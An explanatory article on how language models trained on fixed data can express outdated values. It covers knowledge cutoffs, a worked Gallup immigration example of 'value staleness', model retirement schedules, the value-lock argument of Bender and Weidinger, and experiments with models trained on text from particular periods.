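# Outdated values in language models that stay in use after training

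## What a trained model fixes, and how long it stays in use

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do many tools that draft letters, screen job applications or answer customers. A model's behaviour comes from its *weights*, billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training. A version whose weights no longer change is called a *snapshot*. People keep using a snapshot for months or years after its training ends, and some of the questions they ask it are moral or political, such as whether a country should admit fewer immigrants, how strictly to bring up a child, or which words for a group of people are offensive.

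Public attitudes sometimes change within a year or two, but a trained model's weights do not change with them. The model may therefore answer with the attitudes of an earlier public. If enough people take its advice or borrow its prose, it may even hold back the newer attitudes, a worry that Emily Bender and colleagues called *value-lock* in 2021. Both possibilities depend on what training fixes, when it fixes it, and how long people keep using the model.

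### One model, several dates

Training has two main stages. In *pretraining*, the developer runs a very large amount of text through the model, which predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). After each prediction, a procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more likely. Nobody marks opinions as right or wrong at this stage. The model learns grammar, facts and the opinions common in its text because all of them help with prediction. For example, predicting how an angry letter to a newspaper continues is hard without some knowledge of what people who write such letters think.

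A pretrained model can continue a text in almost any voice. *Post-training* narrows this to the voice of an assistant. The developer trains the model on example answers, then rewards some of its answers over others, based on the preferences of human raters or another AI model, or on a written set of principles.

A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data contain little or no text. Most people mean this date when they ask how old a model is, but a model has other dates too. NVIDIA's documentation for its language model Nemotron 3.5 Lightning gives several (NVIDIA, 2026). It lists five steps: pretraining on more than 20 trillion tokens, further pretraining that teaches the model to predict several tokens at once, fine-tuning on example answers, reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs), and a final compression of the weights. The pretraining data end in September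 2025 and the post-training data in May 2026. NVIDIA released the model on 11 August 2026, so at release its newest pretraining text was about eleven months old and its newest post-training material about three months old.

A cutoff is also the latest date of the training data, not a typical one. Nemotron's English web text comes from crawls made between 2013 and 2025. Its training sets include Social Chemistry 101 and Moral Stories, two collections of everyday moral judgments that researchers gathered from paid online workers around 2020. They also include HelpSteer3, a set of human feedback on model answers, with a listed "collection period" of 2 October 2025. But the same date is listed for SQuAD 2.0, a reading test from 2018, so the column presumably records when NVIDIA fetched each file. The documentation doesn't include the dates when HelpSteer3's raters gave their opinions.

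A model's values can also date from the training of other models. NVIDIA used other models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, to write much of its post-training data. Those models had their own cutoffs and raters, and the text they write can pass their views on to the new model. NVIDIA's staff noticed that some of the teacher models' outputs would "implicitly align with specific political entities or promote nationalistic narratives", and removed those examples with keyword filters. Such filters should catch slogans but would probably miss the same attitudes expressed in other words.

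Written principles also have a date, and a developer may train several generations of models on the same document. For example, a hypothetical model released in the autumn of 2026 could combine web text up to June, ratings from the two years before that, and principles last revised in January. The last date is the day a user asks the model a question.

### Facts, public opinion and the model's own judgments

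Suppose a model's training text ends in the summer of 2024, and two years later someone asks it about immigration to the United States. Three things may have gone out of date.

Factual knowledge is the most obvious thing that training fixes in place. The model has no figures for recent border crossings and doesn't know which laws Congress or the president has changed since it was trained.

A model's information about public opinion is also fixed after training. In June 2024, 55% of American adults told the polling company Gallup that immigration should decrease. By June 2026, the figure was 29%, according to Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026). If a model's training text ends between the two polls and it learned the earlier result correctly, it will describe a majority that no longer exists.

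The model's own judgment is a separate matter. When asked whether the United States *should* reduce immigration, a model may take a side, lean slightly toward one, present both cases or decline to answer. The moral and political judgments it gives are its *expressed values*, a term that makes no claim about inner beliefs.

If a user pastes the 2026 poll into the conversation, the model can use the 29% figure to describe public opinion correctly, but its answer to the "should" question may stay the same. This isn't illogical, since a person who learns that their neighbours have changed their minds may or may not take it as a reason to reconsider. Asking a model what most Americans think therefore measures its knowledge of public opinion, but not the judgments it would give in its own voice.

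### Value staleness, defined and worked through

A model can disagree with today's public for two quite different reasons. It may never have matched the public in the first place, because the people who write on the web, rate answers or draft principles are not a cross-section of anybody. Or it may have matched well enough once, and the public has since moved. Let *M* be the model's answer to some survey question, *P*₀ the public's answer at the time of training and *P*₁ the public's answer now. Then

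*M* − *P*₁ = (*M* − *P*₀) − (*P*₁ − *P*₀)

The left side is the gap an observer sees today. On the right, *M* − *P*₀ is the misfit the model started with, and *P*₁ − *P*₀ is how far the public has moved since. *Value staleness* is the part of today's gap that comes from this movement, so it equals −(*P*₁ − *P*₀). The equation holds because *P*₀ cancels. The only difficulty is getting three comparable numbers.

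Gallup's question on immigration levels is a useful example because the answers have changed so quickly. Interviewers ask whether immigration "should be kept at its present level, increased or decreased". The share answering "decreased" rose from 28% in 2020 to 55% in 2024, then fell to 30% in 2025 and 29% in 2026. Suppose a researcher puts the question many times to a hypothetical model from the summer of 2024, and it answers "decreased" 50% of the time, a figure invented for this example.

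At training, this model's support for cutting immigration was 5 points below the public's (50 − 55). The public's support then fell by 26 points (29 − 55 = −26), so the model is now 21 points above the public (−5 − (−26) = +21). Staleness thus shifted the gap by 26 points, in the opposite direction from the model's small original slant. Someone who first tested the model in 2026 would see only the 21-point gap and might wrongly attribute it to slanted training data.

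A small gap between a model's answers and current public opinion can also be misleading. If the same 2024 model had answered "decreased" only 29% of the time, it would have been 26 points off public opinion at training but would match it exactly now, even though nobody had updated the model.

Opinion can also turn round and come back. Add a second hypothetical model, from 2020, which answers "decreased" 30% of the time:

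| Early summer of | Public wanting a decrease (Gallup) | Gap for the 2020 model (hypothetical 30%) | Gap for the 2024 model (hypothetical 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 28% | +2 | (not yet trained) |
| 2024 | 55% | −25 | −5 |
| 2025 | 30% | 0 | +20 |
| 2026 | 29% | +1 | +21 |

The 2020 model looked badly dated in 2024 and looks current in 2026, though its weights have not changed. The 2024 model was trained on newer text but is now much further from public opinion. So the age of a model's training text does not show how far its values are from the public's, or in which direction. A developer who had updated the older model to match public opinion in the summer of 2024 would have had to reverse the change within a year.

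Sampling error is the least of the problems with these calculations. Gallup gives its 2026 poll a margin of error of 4 points either way, so the difference between two such polls has a margin of about 6 points. Sampling error could easily explain the drop from 30% to 29%, but a fall of 26 points is far too large for that.

*P*₀ is harder to choose, because a model's training text can span many years. Nemotron's web text, for example, runs from 2013 to 2025. The baseline could be the public in 2025, when 30% wanted a decrease, or the average of Gallup's summer readings over all thirteen years, which is 36%. By 2026 the public has moved 1 point from the first baseline and 7 points from the second. The choice doesn't change the total gap, but it changes how much of that gap counts as misfit and how much as staleness, so a study that reports staleness should give its baseline.

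Measured public opinion also depends on who counts as the public and how the question is worded. In a September 2025 survey reported in Stanford Public Pulse's *Legal Immigration*, 23% favored a decrease and 46% favored the present level, on a question that mentioned *legal* immigration. Gallup's figures three months earlier were 30% and 38%. A model could therefore appear seven points out of date only because its answer to one wording was compared with the public's answer to the other. The parties differ far more than the wordings do. In Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong*, the share of Republicans who want a decrease falls from 88% in 2024 to 48% in 2026, a drop of 40 points, compared with 26 for the country as a whole.

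The same article gives a reason to doubt that the whole swing was a change of values. Gallup thinks the Republican shift likely reflects a decline in illegal immigration, a new administration and new political messaging, and that some Republicans softened because they felt somebody was dealing with the problem. The question is about the "present level" of immigration, which was different in 2026 than in 2024, so a respondent whose values hadn't changed could have given different answers in the two years. Answers to Gallup's broader question, whether immigration is a good or a bad thing for the country, moved much less, with "good thing" going from 64% in 2024 to 79% in 2025 and 73% in 2026. An old model's outdated judgment may likewise rest on an outdated fact, in which case correcting the fact might be enough to change the judgment.

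Staleness measures how far a model's values are from a public's current ones, so it doesn't show whether the model is right or wrong. Whether a model should follow that public up to 55% and back down again is a moral question.

### How long snapshots stay in service

If developers replaced every model each month, outdated values would hardly matter except on fast-changing questions. In practice, how long a model stays in use depends mostly on who holds its weights.

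The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own or its partners' machines, and customers send requests over the internet. When leading closed models are released, their newest training text is now about two to five months old. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, and the model reached its first customers on 3 September, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for a model released on 1 September, and Anthropic gives the same cutoff for its successor, Fable 5.2.

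Anthropic retires its models on a published schedule. It says it has deprecated most models, meaning announced their retirement, around a year after release. The dates in its *Model deprecations* roughly fit this, though they vary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was available for about 14 months, until 30 November 2026, and the small, cheap Claude Haiku 3 for about 25. Fable 5.2 will stay available until at least 9 November 2027, when its newest training text will be more than sixteen months old. The gap was longer for Claude Opus 3, which had training text up to August 2023, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, and was retired some 28 months later, on 5 January 2026.

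OpenAI keeps its models available for a similar length of time. It will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after the snapshot's date, and the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o in January 2027, 29 months after its date. Google Cloud announces a stable model's retirement date once the next stable version is out, rather than at launch.

These dates have exceptions. Amazon and Google set separate timetables for the Claude models on their cloud platforms, and OpenAI sometimes lets a developer pay for dedicated capacity that keeps a model running after its shutdown date. Still, most customers do lose access to a closed model, often sooner than they would like. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested four models for bias in September 2025 by having them make investment decisions about start-ups, and returned to them a year later. The providers had retired two of the models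 and withdrawn a third from the route Facchini had used to reach it. The fourth was still available under the same name but responded differently, since providers can change a deployed service without renaming it.

When a model snapshot is retired, products that depend on it have to be updated. Make, a company whose software links other programs into automatic workflows, warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow calling Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that day until its owner chose another model. Until then, such a workflow could run on the old snapshot without anyone thinking about it. Even a forced update does not bring a product fully up to date. Make suggested replacing Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.6, whose training text ends in August 2025, so a customer who made this switch on the last day moved to a model whose training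 text had ended more than nine months earlier.

The turnover also causes problems for research on models' values. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology from 2018 onwards. Of those that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6% used at least one version that its provider had deprecated by June 2026, and 34.3% used one that had already been shut down. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models named an exact snapshot. A published finding about the opinions of "GPT-4" may therefore describe a model that researchers can no longer test and whose dates readers can't establish.

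Open-weight models are another matter. Here the developer publishes the weights, anyone may download them, and no one can call them back. *AI Brown and AI Koditex (2025)*, a project that collects samples of machine-written English and Czech, draws the contrast sharply: it mostly does not bother to sample open models, because it can archive them whole, while the original GPT-3 of 2020 is "probably lost forever". (Anthropic has since promised to preserve the weights of its retired models, and hopes to make them publicly available again at some point.)

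Old open models can certainly last, but it is much less certain how many people still use them. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts downloads from Hugging Face, the main public library of such models. By 23 May 2026, the most downloaded model in the popular class of 7 to 9 billion parameters (in effect, weights) was the instruction-following version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024, with 152.4 million downloads. Llama 2 7B, from 2023, had 31.2 million. But these are running totals, which can only go up, and automated software tests inflate them by downloading the same file repeatedly. The totals can also understate use, since a company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of people.

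Other evidence points to faster turnover. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, Meta's share of the text that open models processed fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. The figures cover only each month's ten busiest open models, so zero means that no Llama model made the list. *Open AI in the Wild (2026)*, a study of a large Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines, found members putting their effort into tools that outlast any one model, because individual models go out of date so quickly. Enthusiasts and customers who look for the best current model do seem to switch often. A firm with a working product and no reason to change it might keep using an old model, and that use would barely show up in either set of data.

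An old model can also persist less visibly, when developers give it further training and release the result as a new model. Lambert and Brand find that about a tenth of these new derivatives were still based on Meta's Llama family through early 2026, although Meta had released little in the preceding year. A model adapted from Llama 3.1 in February 2026 had a new name and release date, but unless its developer also added newer text, what it had learnt in pretraining came from July 2024 at the latest.

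## The argument that frozen models preserve outdated norms

The worry that language models preserve old norms got its name from a paper that is mostly about other things. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether language models were growing too big, and much of their answer concerns energy use, biased training data and people's habit of mistaking fluent text for understanding. Four paragraphs, under the heading "Static Data/Changing Social Views", deal with the passage of time. They don't set out the reasoning in steps, but it comes to roughly this:

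1. Social movements change norms partly by changing language. They introduce new terms and retell past events, and some of this reaches the online text from which models learn.
2. A model trained on a fixed collection of text misses later changes, and may learn recent ones only in part because older text outweighs them.
3. Retraining a large model costs so much that even big companies probably can't do it often enough to keep up.
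4. Technology built on such a model therefore risks keeping older, less inclusive understandings in force.

The last step also assumes that later training won't correct the old norms, and that people take enough notice of a model's output for it to matter. Bender and colleagues allow that fine-tuning might help correct the old norms, but only if developers can find text that captures the new ways of seeing an issue and can test whether the model has learnt them.

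### The Wikipedia example and its limits

The argument's main example is Black Lives Matter, the American movement against police violence towards Black people, and its effect on Wikipedia, which most developers use as training text. In *Black Lives Matter in Wikipedia* (2016), Twyman and colleagues studied the editing of articles about the movement, its protests and 37 deaths associated with it. They found that articles about the eleven deaths before 2014 took an average of 361 days to appear. The average fell to 107 days for the ten deaths in 2014 and 51 days for the sixteen after that. Editors also went back to earlier cases. The article on the shooting of Rekia Boyd appeared 1,133 days after the event, so a model trained on any copy of Wikipedia from those three years would have had no article about it to learn from.

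The averages probably overstate the change. The researchers collected their data in April 2016, so the longest delay they could record for a death after 2014 was about sixteen months, and deaths that got an article later are missing from the data. But they also counted more articles about deaths in the sixteen months after 2014 than about deaths in the five years before 2014, which the collection date can't explain.

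More coverage doesn't necessarily mean new values, however. On the discussion page for the movement's main article, editors argued over how to keep the text neutral. One of the most active asked whether the killing of Oscar Grant in 2009 had really inspired a movement that began four years later, or whether the link was "some revisionist history". A model trained on the newer Wikipedia would learn that people thought these deaths worth recording and connected them with one another, without necessarily adopting the movement's judgment of them.

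Bender and colleagues add that movements with little media attention may leave almost no trace in the data, a caveat that holds up better than the rest of the argument. News outlets tend to pass over peaceful protest in favour of dramatic or violent events, which they usually cover critically. The way developers collect text leaves out still more. One large web collection excludes every page containing any of about 400 banned words, most of them to do with sex, and so loses some pages written by and for gay people. Few pages link to blogs in which older adults discuss age discrimination, so the programs that gather web pages are less likely to find those blogs. These gaps are misfit rather than staleness because they exist from the day of training, and a developer who retrains on newer text gathered in the same way will reproduce them.

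### From an outdated model to a slower society

Later in 2021, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, a group based mainly at DeepMind, extended the argument in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* to how an outdated model might affect the society using it. People once referred to doctors and lawyers as "he" by default and now also use "she" or "they". The word "queer" was widely a slur before gay and transgender people reclaimed it. Weidinger and colleagues argue that if a widely used model keeps producing the older usage, such changes may become harder to make, and the model could even hinder movements that use language to shift power.

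They also describe how old norms might return through training. People start using a model's categories in their own writing, some of that writing becomes training text, and the next model learns the same categories. Retraining wouldn't break this cycle and might even feed it, so this problem is more serious than the one Bender and colleagues described.

The way a system selects words can add to the effect. Suppose 60% of the training text describes a family as a married man and woman with children, and 40% describes it more broadly. A system that always picks the most likely continuation could give the first description every time. Many systems now pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, which weakens the effect but still favors the more common description.

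Weidinger and colleagues class exclusionary language as a risk that researchers have already observed, but they say only that it is "possible to envisage" the cycle through later training data. They also make an exception for models built to represent a particular community and period.

### The premises after five years

Few people dispute that movements change language and norms. But in defining value-lock, Bender and colleagues assume that the older understanding is the less inclusive one, and public opinion doesn't always become more inclusive. In the immigration example, using the 2020 model until 2024 would have kept the more inclusive attitude in circulation.

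The evidence so far supports the second premise's claim about dilution. *Dated Data* (2024) presents a method for estimating which version of a source, such as Wikipedia, a model has mostly learnt, and finds that this version is often older than the developer's stated cutoff suggests. This happens because recent web crawls contain a good deal of much older text, and because deduplication software often misses slightly different copies of the same outdated document. The evidence concerns versions of documents rather than values, but a new moral framing would have to compete with old text in the same way.

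A newly learnt value can also disappear during post-training. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) gave a model additional training meant to instil compassion for animals, then trained it either to be a helpful assistant or to write code. The helpfulness training reduced the model's compassion more than the coding training did. The paper concludes that any value missing from the helpfulness examples is at risk, although it tested only compassion for animals.

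The amount of old text in the training data matters less than it did in 2021. Bender and colleagues were writing about models such as GPT-3, which largely continued text according to patterns in its training data. Developers can now also set a model's expressed values much more directly through post-training, which can override even views that are common in the pretraining text.

The prediction about retraining has been the least accurate. Since the summer of 2025, the leading developers have added newer text to their models' training data about twice a year. Anthropic's training data ended in August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6, in January 2026 for Opus 4.7 and in June 2026 for all four models in its current range. Its *Claude Fable 5* came out on 9 June 2026, and a successor with training text five months newer followed twelve weeks later. OpenAI has moved at a similar pace. According to eWeek's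 *GPT-5.6 Rumors* (2026), the company's main model in June 2026, GPT-5.5, had a cutoff of 1 December 2025. OpenAI gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, which reached its first customers in September.

Developers release new models more often than they move the training cutoff forward. The research group Epoch AI lists at least seven OpenAI models that set a new record on its capabilities index between April 2025 and March 2026. But a new model does not always have newer training data. Anthropic's Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all have the same January 2026 cutoff.

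Bender and colleagues doubted that companies could fully retrain their models often enough, and a cutoff date doesn't show whether a developer trained a new model from scratch or continued training an existing one. The difference hardly matters to their argument, since either method can bring in newer text. The premise may still hold for organisations with less money and for languages in which people publish little, but it is no longer a good reason to expect outdated values from the companies whose models most people use.

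The conclusion therefore needs support other than the cost of retraining. If today's models keep old norms in force, the more likely causes are that the new norms are scarce in the data, that post-training doesn't reinforce them, or that customers keep using an old snapshot. Bender and colleagues' remarks on choosing data and testing the result now seem more important than the prediction that preceded them.

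Developers' choices about training data affect Weidinger and colleagues' cycle. Microsoft AI (2026) says that it pretrains MAI-Thinking-1 without any text deliberately generated by language models, and tries to remove such text from what it collects. NVIDIA, as noted earlier, used other models to write much of its post-training data. Even a perfect filter for machine-written text would leave part of the cycle intact, because people who have absorbed a model's categories can repeat them in articles they write unaided.

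### Three things called lock-in

Writers on this subject use "lock-in" for at least three situations, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

One way outdated norms persist is through the continued use of an old model. This is the closest to value-lock in its original sense, and it is the easiest to end, because whoever runs the product can switch to another model.

Developers can also entrench norms by choosing a model's values and applying them at scale. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) places this in a long history of technologies that entrench their designers' values. One of its examples is Interstate 20 in Atlanta, which the city's mayor described as a boundary between white and Black neighbourhoods. A language model can have this effect on the day of its release. If a company decides how its model should talk about religion or gender,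 the decision affects every conversation on those subjects. The company can also carry the decision over unchanged into the next model, and newer training text alone won't undo it.

Survey evidence suggests that newer models don't necessarily come closer to the public's moral views. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave models from most of the major developers a questionnaire based on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgment rests on several concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty. The models' answers differed from those of a nationally representative sample of people, and the more capable models differed more. More capable models are usually newer, so age is a poor explanation for the gap. The results don't show whether developers intended the gap.

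The last situation is an irreversible state of a whole population, and this is what "lock-in" means from here on unless qualified. Its best-known theorist, the philosopher William MacAskill, argues in *What We Owe the Future* that very advanced AI could allow a group in power to preserve its values indefinitely, because software can be copied exactly and doesn't age, and because a globally dominant system of values would have no rivals left to displace it. The economist Robin Hanson replies, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive everyone in them and still change their values a great deal, and software that nobody maintains decays. Hanson thinks MacAskill's scenario requires a single power to take over the world, probably through a very sudden jump in AI ability, and considers that unlikely.

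An old customer service chatbot is far from any of this. *ProgressGym* (2024), a set of tests for whether AI systems can follow changing values, nevertheless treats lock-in as a pressing concern with existing systems. To show that the first two situations lead to the third, one would have to show that models change what people believe, that most of them push beliefs in the same direction, and that the change lasts after the models are replaced. Bender and colleagues' argument covers none of these steps, and Weidinger and colleagues sketch only some of them.

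### Whether a model should follow present opinion

The argument so far treats falling behind as a fault in a model. Soon after Bender and colleagues' paper appeared, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg questioned a related assumption in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). He agreed with much of the paper but objected that it favours models of the world as Bender and colleagues think it should be, when a model that reflects language as people actually use it is at least as legitimate. Scholars who study past societies through their texts need the old attitudes left in. One reader replied that Bender and colleagues were listing possible harms, not prescribing how every model must behave, and that web text isn't a faithful sample of how people use language. Both points seem right. A model frozen in 2019 is a good instrument for studying 2019, and Weidinger and colleagues' exception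 allows for that use. The dispute matters for models that give advice in the present.

The case for following the public rests mainly on legitimacy. In an earlier article, *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel points out that developers can't align a model with value itself, only with somebody's beliefs about value. Even a developer who found the true moral theory couldn't expect to persuade everyone of it, and building it into a powerful technology anyway would be a form of domination. Gabriel and Ghazavi add that people have a right to contribute to decisions about technologies that deeply affect them, and that wide discussion is likely to reveal considerations that any one group would miss.

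These are good reasons to consult people but weaker reasons to match opinion polls. Someone who tells Gallup that immigration should decrease hasn't agreed that a chatbot should recommend this to others. Gabriel himself proposes principles that people with different outlooks could all accept, and a majority view in a survey may fall well short of that standard.

The most familiar objection is that majorities can be badly wrong. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) imagines powerful AI systems built by the ancient Greeks, who might have given them many values that people now find unethical. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) raises the possibility that we are failing to recognise moral catastrophes happening now. Other cases are less speculative. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people with few opportunities may come to expect little, so a model that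 learns from their preferences could endorse their deprivation. In the Moral Machine experiment, which asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare, respondents in poorer countries tended to give more weight to the lives of high-status people. Gabriel and Ghazavi take this as a warning against adopting values directly from survey results.

Somebody still has to decide which majorities are wrong, though, and a company's staff may share the errors of the society they belong to. Gabriel and Ghazavi acknowledge that a whole society can be wrong, and they cite the philosopher Allen Buchanan's work on institutions and practices that make such errors less likely. That work is a reason to protect open argument rather than to trust developers' judgment over the public's. The objection also holds only if moral error exists, which some philosophers deny.

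Attitudes can also change quickly and then change back. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) gives the example of the Covid-19 pandemic, when many people came to see refusing to share health or location data as irresponsible, although shortly before they would have seen it as a matter of principle. A model that follows every such change would give unstable advice. But freezing one position makes what the paper calls a "contingent moral snapshot" appear universal. The *Overview* recommends that developers revise AI systems' goals deliberately as moral understanding improves, and guard against unintended drift. Developers could do this by averaging opinion over several years, or by waiting until a change has lasted. Either rule deliberately keeps the model behind current opinion, which is a real drawback when a change turns out to be permanent.

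It is also unclear which public a model should follow. American Republicans and Democrats disagree sharply about immigration, and the same model may serve users in a hundred countries. Gabriel rejects the idea that whoever governs a territory may settle the matter, because some oppressive practices have wide local support, and suggests looking for principles that people across cultures could endorse for their own different reasons. Human rights are the leading candidate, but the most widely accepted ones mostly forbid things, such as violence against the person, and give little guidance on how many immigrants a country should admit. Combining individual views is also difficult, because people's preferences are often inconsistent and depend on how one describes the choice. Voting theorists have also proved that no method of combining rankings satisfies all of a small set of mild conditions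 of reasonableness.

Some researchers want models to learn how values improve rather than copy the values of any one date. *ProgressGym* pursues this with historical text, and *X-Risk Analysis* expresses hope for systems that can do original moral philosophy and point out inconsistencies in existing views. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky earlier proposed aligning AI with what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. All of these approaches need an account of what counts as improvement, and people who disagree about a moral change will often disagree about whether it was progress. MacAskill would like humanity to reflect for a long period before it makes any irreversible choice. Hanson concedes that more deliberation probably wouldn't hurt, but doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values in the past. Hanson also fears that a central authority strong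 enough to enforce a long period of reflection could itself cause lock-in.

A more modest option is for the model to present several views and leave the judgment to the user. This respects reasonable disagreement, which the *Overview* asks of AI systems in general, and reduces the damage when one view is out of date. But the list of views can also be out of date. If the training text contains almost nothing from a new movement, the model can't include that movement's position and will present the older disagreement as if it were complete.

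A model could instead stay neutral. Gabriel and Ghazavi argue that no technology used on a large scale is neutral in its effects, because it always makes some outcomes more likely than others. A model can still decline to take sides on contested questions, which is a narrower and more achievable kind of neutrality, but which questions are contested changes over time. Bender and colleagues mention the #MeToo movement, which challenged sexual behaviour by powerful men that many people had long treated as acceptable or even blamed on the women involved. A model trained before the movement might offer balanced arguments about conduct that most people now condemn.

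## Experiments with models trained on text from known periods

Researchers can test whether the date of a model's training text affects the norms it expresses. They train several copies of one model by the same method, on similar amounts of text from different periods, and give every copy the same test. If the copies differ by more than chance would explain, the text must be the reason. Comparisons between released models are less clean, because a developer who moves the training cutoff forward usually changes the model's size, data sources and post-training as well.

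The design can't show which feature of the text made the difference, because writing from 1955 differs from writing from 2015 in slang, subject matter and genre as well as in norms. How much a result shows about norms therefore depends heavily on the test. The tests so far vary widely, from predicting the words of next year's news to judging whether a married woman should take a job.

### Losses over two to five years

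The early studies measured how well models predicted text. In *Mind the Gap* (2021), Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues trained pairs of identical models with 287 million parameters each, tiny by today's standards. One model in each pair learned from articles published up to September 2017, and the other from the same amount of text running to the end of 2019. Both models then predicted 24,000 further articles from 2018 and 2019.

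The measure was perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric average probability that a model gives to each word that comes next. On the larger of two news collections, the older model had a perplexity of 21.3 and the newer one 18.4, a difference of 16%. These correspond to average probabilities of 4.7% and 5.4% for the right word. The difference was 8% on scientific abstracts and 6% on the smaller news collection, and in all three collections it grew as the test articles got further from 2017. The size of the difference depends partly on the newer model's training text. In the larger news collection, 35% of that text came from the two test years, compared with 6% in the smaller one.

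The older model fell behind fastest on names and numbers, and faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle. It also had trouble predicting "MeToo" and "BlackLivesMatter", the names of movements that Bender and colleagues use as examples. But how well a model predicts the word "MeToo" is not a reliable measure of whether it condemns the conduct that the movement exposed.

Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, measured how much performance on practical tasks suffers when a model's training text and test text come from different periods. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on examples from one period at a time and tested it on examples from others. The losses varied widely across their eight tasks. Scores fell by as much as 40 points out of 100 over five years when the model had to tell from a single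 tweet whether an American politician was a Republican or a Democrat, but by about 1 point when it had to guess how many stars a Yelp reviewer had given.

The political result may be due to a change in the share of tweets written by each party. In 2015, Republicans had written more than twice as many of the tweets as Democrats, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. A classifier trained on the 2015 tweets would tend to guess "Republican" too often in 2020, even if neither party had changed its views.

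Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2021), in *Opinions are Made to be Changed*, came closer to values. They collected tweets from 2014 to 2019 about gender equality and about healthcare, and labelled each as supporting or opposing according to its hashtags, which they then removed. A small neural network learned to recognise the stance from the remaining words. They trained it on one year and tested it on the same year or a later one:

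| Years between training and test | Gender equality: score | Change | Healthcare: score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.653 | | 0.664 | |
| 1 | 0.591 | −9.5% | 0.590 | −11.1% |
| 3 | 0.567 | −13.2% | 0.562 | −15.4% |
| 5 | 0.554 | −15.2% | 0.542 | −18.4% |

About three fifths of the five-year loss had already appeared after one year. The five-year figures come from a single pair of years, 2014 and 2019. The hashtag-based labels were wrong for about 11% of the tweets the researchers checked by hand.

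Most of this loss seems to come from changing vocabulary. Alkhalifa and colleagues also updated the network's numerical representations of words using newer tweets, while keeping the old labelled examples. This reduced the five-year loss to 5.4% for gender equality and 7.2% for healthcare. Because the labelled examples were unchanged, the improvement must have come from updated information about how people used words. An outdated classifier might misread a feminist's tweet, but it only recognises stances and has no view of feminism that could become outdated.

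### Novels from seven decades

Another way to look for old norms is to examine what a model writes. Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, collected 593 bestselling novels from 1950 to 2019. They fine-tuned three existing models, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemini 1.0 Pro, separately on each decade's books. (*ProgressGym* builds its historical models in a similar way.) Each version then completed a set of sentences 50 times, and GPT-4 sorted the completions by the kind of person they described. One of the sentences began "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is". Llama's versions completed it as follows:

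| Novels from the | Woman | Man | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 8% | 60% | 32% |
| 1960s | 4% | 50% | 46% |
| 1970s | 8% | 62% | 30% |
| 1980s | 4% | 62% | 34% |
| 1990s | 12% | 36% | 52% |
| 2000s | 12% | 36% | 52% |
| 2010s | 22% | 42% | 36% |

With 50 completions per version, the rise from 8% to 22% means an increase from four women to eleven, and the differences between neighbouring decades could easily be due to chance. Grouping the decades gives a firmer result. The four versions up to the 1980s made the chief executive a woman in 12 of 200 completions (6%), and the three later versions did so in 23 of 150 (15%).

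On two measures, the older novels produced the less prejudiced model, which is another exception to the assumption that older text is less inclusive. When completing a sentence about someone defacing a monument, the 1950s version associated the act with Islam in 22% of completions, compared with 48% for the 2010s version. The share of mathematicians who were Black fell from 28% to 6% between the same two versions.

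The base models had biases before they were fine-tuned on novels, so Madhusudan and colleagues needed to separate those biases from the effect of the books. Their main argument is that the three base models, from different companies, showed similar patterns after fine-tuning. Averaged over the decades, the nurse was a woman in 69% to 73% of completions, and the chief executive was a man in 47% to 53%. This isn't very strong evidence, because models trained on much the same web text may have shared those associations from the start. The design is more convincing because all seven Llama versions began with identical weights. The base model's biases therefore can't by themselves explain why the versions differ.

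What the base model already knew could still be part of the explanation. Madhusudan and colleagues report that the term "CEO" doesn't occur in the 1950s novels, and they count it as an advantage of their method that the model can still answer questions about CEOs. To do so, the 1950s version must have combined what it learned about men and women from the novels with what it already knew about companies. Old novels may also partly signal which period to imitate, while the base model supplies a modern idea of what the 1950s were like.

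When a model makes most chief executives men in these completions, it is reproducing a pattern in fiction rather than making a moral judgment. Its answer to a direct question might still be that women should run companies.

### Models that have read only old text

Training a model from scratch on old text avoids the problem of a modern base model, as long as the text includes nothing newer. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters. They trained it on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of it from books in Harvard's library. To teach it to answer questions, they used example answers that could contain only words from a passage written before the cutoff, plus common function words such as "the" and "this".

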